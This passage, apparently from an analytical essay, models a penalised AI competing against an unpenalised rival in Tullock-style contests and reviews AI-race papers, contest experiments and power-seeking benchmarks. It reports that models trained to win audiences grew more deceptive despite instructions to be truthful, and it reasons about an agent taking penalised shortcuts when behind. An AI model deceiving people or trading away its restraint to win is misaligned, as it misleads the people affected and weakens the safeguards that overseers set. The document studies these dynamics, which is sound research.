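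When true costs differ, the sides may also disagree about what counts as the same penalty. Suppose R's true cost is 2 per unit of effort and U's is 1. Without penalties, R wins a third of the prize and keeps 11.1, and U keeps 44.4. If both accept a penalty of 1 per unit of effort, R's share rises to 40 percent and the sides keep 24 and 48. If each penalty instead equals that side's true cost, R's share stays at a third and they keep 22.2 and 55.6. Both arrangements benefit both sides, but R would argue for equal amounts and U for equal proportions.

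### Restraint when recklessness endangers everyone

So far, R has had nothing to gain from restraint except a change in its rival's behaviour. AI developers may have another reason to hold back, because a disaster caused by any one of them could harm them all.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds this risk to a Tullock contest. Each player decides how much to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. Loosening restrictions has no direct cost.

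In every pure equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, even if they value winning very differently. A player that is more careful than the rest can improve its chance of winning without adding any risk by loosening its restrictions up to the loosest existing level, so it always does. The player that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe determines which levels can last, because if it would not loosen its restrictions further, neither would anyone else. No restraint is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one when the contest is decisive enough.

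Polborn gives a formula for the safest equilibrium when risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. If both players consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, the probability of catastrophe is 2.3 percent when r is 1, 6.7 percent when r is 3 and 42 percent when r is 30, provided the technology can produce that much risk. So players who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win may still accept a large chance of it.

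A penalty on R alone would do little in this model. In the case with r = 1, suppose R visibly commits to half of its equilibrium level of risk. U's best reply is to reduce its own risk level from 2.3 to 2.1 percent, which becomes the risk everyone faces. R's chance of winning falls from 50 to 36 percent, and its expected payoff falls by almost half. U competes less hard, as in the ordinary contest, but the change is much too small to compensate R.

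The result that R and U end up equally restrained assumes that loosening restraints uses no resources. Polborn notes that if it does use resources, players who value winning considerably less may loosen theirs less than the others do. An R with a heavy share penalty could then remain more restrained than U in equilibrium, as it does in the ordinary contest.

Polborn's players are more careful when they face more competitors, as long as none of them values winning more than it fears catastrophe. At r = 3, the risk falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 2.6 percent with ten, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide the outcome. A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has the opposite result. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms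 shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. The paper also finds that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

Restraining effort can reduce safety as well as speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which wins the contest, and safety. It calls the extra cost of making a system safe the safety tax, and uses a parameter θ to measure how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the price of computing power rises for everyone, developers buy less for both purposes, and matching penalties on all computing have the same effect on their choices.

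Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, the higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to additional computing. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each developer halves its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster rise by about 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, they fall by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker systems. A matching penalty would probably work better if it applied only to computing used for performance.

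Someone who wanted R to accept a penalty could also compensate R with cheaper computing. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rival can barely compete and the subsidised developer is free to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse. Even subsidising the more careful developer can backfire, since a less careful rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many parameter combinations but did not prove them.

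Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares one laboratory's restraint with a rule that binds every laboratory. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. The odds depend on the difference between arrival dates, unlike in a Tullock contest, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.

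When the three laboratories race, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. They would do best as a group if each spent only 0.06 percent. The table gives Gan's results for this level of spending and for two milder forms of restraint.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained |
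| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A limit that applies to one laboratory alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the risk reduction it would achieve if it applied to everyone. Under Gan's formulas, if one laboratory goes down to 0.06 percent alone, its chance of the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. At 5 percent, the restrained laboratory loses only a few percent. If all three go down to 0.06 percent, each one's payoff more than triples.

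Rivals don't always slow down when one laboratory holds back. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which changes its incentives in two ways. Among three or more equal laboratories, a month's lead now adds more to a rival's chance of winning, which encourages speed. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. For small changes from an equal start, Gan finds that rivals slow down when the prize, divided by the value each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. Below that, they speed up.

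With two laboratories, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the threshold is 3, equal to the ratio in Gan's main case, so slight restraint there leaves the rivals' research unchanged and only larger restraint slows them. With four, the threshold is 8, and the same prize would lead the rivals to speed up.

Gan's percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the importance of arriving early so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research. The threshold for the rivals' response doesn't depend on either choice.

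Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common limit would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. In this model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can respond if another breaks the pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously while each observes the other's progress. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises over time.

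Two strategies in the model are racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and pacing, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up and a leader pauses once it is far enough above the threshold. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only pacing is. Firms that care only about profit can therefore restrain themselves without a binding rule if disaster is likely enough and each can see what the other is doing. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

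## Do experiments and measurements bear the model out?

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the Tullock model predicts, and those at a disadvantage often don't cut back. AI researchers have measured how much impact penalties reduce the performance of systems that work alone. But there seems to be no published experiment in which an AI system with a power penalty competes for resources against one without, so R's predicted shares remain untested for such agents.

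### Contests between unequal people

In almost all contest experiments, people spend more than they would in the Nash equilibrium, and their behaviour varies widely (Sheremeta, 2013). If both sides overspent by 50 percent, the ratio of their efforts would stay the same, and so would the division of the prize. R would be affected only if the weaker and stronger sides departed from the prediction by different percentages.

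*Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2021) compared two-player Tullock contests in which the players had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, and the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively to their opponents. In the model, however, unequal abilities make both players spend less. In a second study that varied the size of the gap, disadvantaged players either gave up or matched their opponents, while advantaged players exploited their position. The paper attributes this behaviour to a desire to win, and its analysis suggests that money mattered less to players when the contest was biased.

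Fonseca (2009) found a similar split in an earlier experiment, *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*. Thirty people competed in pairs for a prize of 200 units over 30 rounds, with new pairs each round. The computer chose the winner by drawing a coloured ball from a virtual bag. Each unit of spending bought the stronger player seven balls and the weaker player three. Another 30 people played the same game with equal abilities. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* used a smaller gap, with two lottery tickets per point for the stronger player and one for the weaker. Its 192 students competed for 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points in the last 10.

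The table compares average spending in the later rounds with the equilibrium, where r is 1 and both players in a pair should spend the same.

| Experiment | Player | Predicted spending | Observed spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fonseca, prize of 200 | Equal | 50 | 85.4 |
| | Weaker | 42 | 61.4 |
| | Stronger | 42 | 62.1 |
| *Asymmetric Discouragement*, prize of 200 | Equal | 50 | 60.3 |
| | Weaker | 44.4 | 54.0 |
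| | Stronger | 44.4 | 58.7 |
| *Asymmetric Discouragement*, prize of 1,000 | Equal | 250 | 260.3 |
| | Weaker | 222.2 | 191.2 |
| | Stronger | 222.2 | 259.0 |

Fonseca's averages fit the model's comparisons between players well. The two sides spent almost the same amount, and less than equal players did, although both overspent by nearly half. The individual choices fit much worse. About a third of the weaker players' bids were 20 or less, and 15 percent were above 140, whereas in equilibrium every bid would be 42. Someone who saw only these bids might think the contest was decisive enough to make the weaker side randomise, but r was 1.

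Overspending also lowered the weaker players' payoffs. Fonseca estimates that their expected payoff in the last ten rounds was about 2.6 units per round instead of the predicted 18, and that the stronger players' expected payoff was 74 instead of 98.

With the prize of 1,000, the weaker players in the other experiment held back more than the model predicts. Their spending rose from 155 points in the first three of these rounds to 230 in the last three, but the more risk-averse half of each session played the weaker role first and the other half played it later. Estimates that allow for risk aversion still put weaker players' spending 65 to 74 points below that of evenly matched players, so risk aversion doesn't explain the whole gap. The paper attributes the stronger players' persistence to disappointment, because they expect to win and so feel a loss more. An unconstrained AI would behave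 this way only if its training had given it a similar reaction.

In these experiments the disadvantage was in ability. Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages*, made costs unequal, which is closer to the case of R. Four players competed in two semi-finals and a final for a prize of 240, and each unit of effort cost a player either 1 or 2.5. The researchers ran four versions with 100 participants each. All four players had low costs in one version and high costs in another. The other two versions had two players of each type. In one of these, the semi-finals matched players with equal costs, and in the other, each semi-final matched a high-cost player against a low-cost player.

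When like met like in the semi-finals, the model predicts that each high-cost player would spend 4.9 in that round, compared with 15 if all four had high costs, because winning a semi-final is worth less to a player who will then meet a stronger opponent. But high-cost players did not spend less in either mixed version, and in the final they sometimes spent more against a low-cost opponent than against an equal. Low-cost players did spend less in the final when they faced a high-cost opponent, as predicted. Total spending was not reliably lower in the mixed contests, but this is weak evidence against the model, because the predicted fall was only from 180 to 169 in the version where like met like. The high-cost players' failure to spend less is much harder to reconcile with the model.

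Other evidence on unequal costs suggests the opposite. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* summarises a 2016 study by Rockenbach and Waligora in which high-cost players spent substantially less when their rivals had a two-to-one cost advantage, while low-cost players spent about as much as in an equal contest. At four to one, both sides spent less. Rockenbach and Waligora also co-wrote *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, so that paper and the 2016 study may not be fully independent.

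Fonseca also tested what happens when the stronger player commits first. With a seven-to-three advantage, the first player should spend 86 and the second should stay out, much as U can keep R out by moving first when κ is 2 or more. First players spent an average of only 64 in the last ten rounds. Many second players then spent little or nothing, but others replied with very large bids that lost them money on average.

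These results are better evidence about U than about R, at least if people direct U's spending. The weaker players in the laboratory had real disadvantages and ordinary human motives, including a wish to beat a favoured opponent. R's disadvantage is instead a term in its objective that makes effort less attractive. Unless its training also gave it a desire to win for its own sake, R would probably hold back more reliably than a disadvantaged person does.

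### Why the rival may not relax

Theory also supports discouragement under narrower conditions than the experiments' designs suggest. Drugov and Ryvkin divide contest models by how total effort responds when both players improve equally. It stays the same if abilities enter through Tullock's formula, where only relative ability counts, but changes if the improvement lowers marginal costs, even when the players remain equal. In marginal-cost models, the effect of inequality therefore depends on what the modeller holds fixed while making the players unequal.

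Making a contest more unequal can leave total effort unchanged, reduce it or increase it, depending on what is held fixed. With a prize of 100, r = 1 and both marginal costs at 2, total effort is 25. If one cost falls to 1 and the other rises to 3, the average cost stays the same and so does total effort. The original contest is equivalent to one where both costs are 1 and each player values the prize at 50. Changing those valuations to 75 and 25 keeps their average fixed but reduces total effort to 18.75. If the original costs instead change to 1 and 2.65, which keeps the sum of their squares fixed, total effort rises to 27.4.

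This doesn't remove R's penalty, since a higher κ still lowers R's effort and share in the Tullock contest with r at most 1. But it does undermine the assumption that a rival will ease off against a weaker opponent. Drugov and Ryvkin point out that when players differ in ability, both cut their effort equally only in Tullock's formula and one closely related model. In other models, the stronger player tries harder as the weaker one gives up.

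One example uses a different success function, in which a player's advantage multiplies its own effort and divides its rival's. With a prize of 1 and a cost equal to the square of effort, equal players each choose an effort of 0.5. If one becomes stronger by a factor of 1.1, it raises its effort to 0.55, while the weaker player lowers its effort to about 0.45 and wins 31 percent of the time. Total effort rises slightly.

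R's share is sensitive to this because R stays in the contest at high cost ratios only if U cuts its spending. Suppose the prize is 100, r and both true costs are 1, and U overspends as much as Fonseca's equal players did, about 1.7 times the equilibrium amount. U then spends 42.7 regardless of κ. If R anticipates this, a κ of 2 leaves it with 7.6 percent of the prize instead of the equilibrium 33 percent, and R drops out at a κ of about 2.3. At a κ of 2, U would even keep slightly more than in equilibrium, 49.7 instead of 44.4, so it would have little reason to stop overspending. A rival that overspends as human players do could therefore harm R far more than the basic model predicts.

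### Falling behind in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a different kind of restraint. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points.

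A winner that had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback grew with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and participants made unsafe choices more often in it than in the other two.

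The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen safe development and was in an average position, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of choosing unsafe development by 80 to 90 percent.

Falling behind gives the paper its title, but the evidence that it causes recklessness is weaker than the evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind went with about 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the same estimates imply that each step behind went with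 16 to 19 percent lower odds. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

A participant in this race could abandon restraint at any time, whereas R keeps its penalty for as long as its designers leave it in place. In the Tullock contest, this can reverse the reaction to a rival's lead. With a prize of 100, r = 1 and κ = 2, R spends 11.1 and U spends 22.2. If U raises its effort to 30, R's best reply falls to 8.7.

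However, R's behaviour can change even if the penalty stays fixed. In a race with many moves, a penalised shortcut may be worth more to R when it is behind. R would take the shortcut whenever the gain exceeded the penalty, unless it were prohibited outright.

The experiment is more relevant to R's owners than to R, because the owners can change their minds. If they respond to a rival's recklessness as the participants did, they might lower λ or retrain R without the penalty. The cost ratio would then fall during the contest, which the model rules out.

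### What penalties cost AI systems that work alone

The oldest measurements come from attainable-utility preservation, a method that penalises changes in what an agent could achieve. In the small grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the penalty's effect on the main task was nearly all or nothing, because agents gave up on the goal only when the penalty weight λ was above 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are measured by how much it disturbs other patterns. With a moderate penalty weight, the agent completed its tasks with a modest loss of reward and avoided many of the side effects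 of ordinary training. When the weight was raised far enough, the agent stopped moving.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures power-seeking more directly. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, which language models labelled for harm, ethical violations and gains in power. Agents that pursued the games' rewards showed some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically. Steering the agents, for example by giving a language model moral instructions, could reduce harmful behaviour, and agents could improve on both measures at once. An agent that starts out both clumsy and harmful may therefore be able to accept some restraint without scoring lower, but this is less likely for an agent already close to the best it can do.

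The agents in these studies had no rival that gained what they gave up, so the results can leave out most of what a power penalty would make an agent lose in a contest. An agent with a λ of 0.5 collects the full reward in the grid world. If the same penalty applied to its share of a contested prize worth 1, its κ would be 2, and it would win a third of the prize at r = 1.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) does include competition. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then compared them with the same models before this training. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. The models became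 more dishonest even when explicitly told to be truthful.

The instructions were not a penalty in the training objective, so the experiment shows how competition can weaken compliance with a request for restraint, not how much a penalty would disadvantage a model. It also doesn't show how many votes a model loses by being honest, because some of the gain in votes may have come from better writing that involved no deception. Separating the effects of deception and better writing would require training a third group of models just as hard for the same audiences, but with a penalty for deception, and having them compete against the others.

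### Why these results do not give a cost ratio

A loss of reward can't be converted into κ, because the same penalty can cause different losses in different tasks. Suppose one task pays 20√x for x units of effort, and each unit costs 1. Without a penalty, an agent puts in 100 units and earns 100 after the cost of effort. A penalty of 1 per unit makes κ equal to 2 against a rival with the same true cost. The agent then puts in 25 units and earns 75, not counting the penalty, which is a 25 percent loss. Another task pays 100 for any effort of at least 25 units and nothing for less. The agent puts in 25 units with or without the penalty, so it loses nothing, although κ is still 2.

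A gain in votes or sales does not by itself determine κ. Suppose the 4.9 percent gain in *Moloch's Bargain* meant that the trained model took 54.9 percent of the votes in a contest that would otherwise have been even. The odds in its favour would then be 1.22. In the Tullock equilibrium these odds equal κ^r, so κ would be 1.22 if r = 1 or 1.48 if r = 0.5. But κ could also be 1 if the trained model was simply more persuasive. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of what each side spent.

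### How an experiment could measure it

A usable experiment would start with two copies of the same agent, trained in the same way except that one has the penalty. The experimenters would first set both copies' efforts themselves and record who wins. They would estimate the decisiveness r from how quickly the odds of winning change with the ratio of efforts. If the penalised copy wins less than half the time at equal effort, the training has also made it less capable, and the experimenters have to count that loss separately from the penalty.

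The experimenters would then let the penalised copy choose its effort against a rival whose effort is known. They would put the unpenalised copy against the same rival and raise the real price of its effort until it chose the same amount. κ is that price divided by the rival's cost. For example, if the prize is 100, r is 1 and the rival spends 22.2, an agent with a cost of 1 should buy 24.9 units. If the penalised copy buys 11.1, the unpenalised copy will match it at a price of 2, so κ is 2 when the rival's cost is 1.

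Repeating the experiment with larger prizes would show whether the penalty applies to effort or to the share won, because the matching price stays the same in the first case and falls in the second. Varying the rival's effort would show whether the penalty acts like a constant marginal cost. If no single price matches the penalised copy's choices against different rivals, it does not, as would be true of a quadratic penalty or a cap.

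A quicker method is to let the two sides compete freely and divide U's effort by R's. In any pure equilibrium, this ratio equals κ when their capabilities are equal or the penalty is the only difference in their costs per unit of effective effort. In the laboratory contests for 1,000 points, however, a point cost both sides the same, so the ratio of their spending should have been 1, but it was about 1.35. An analyst who trusted the equilibrium would have inferred a 35 percent cost disadvantage that did not exist. Experimenters could check for such errors by running contests between unpenalised agents with known differences in cost before introducing a penalty.

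Small penalties would be hard to detect from wins alone. At r = 1, a κ of 1.1 lowers R's chance of winning from 50 to 47.6 percent. An experiment would need about 3,500 independent contests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent significance level. Yet R can lose most of its resources to the same penalty over a long series of contests if winnings are reinvested. Recording effort as well as wins would make the test much more sensitive if the agents' choices varied less than people's do.
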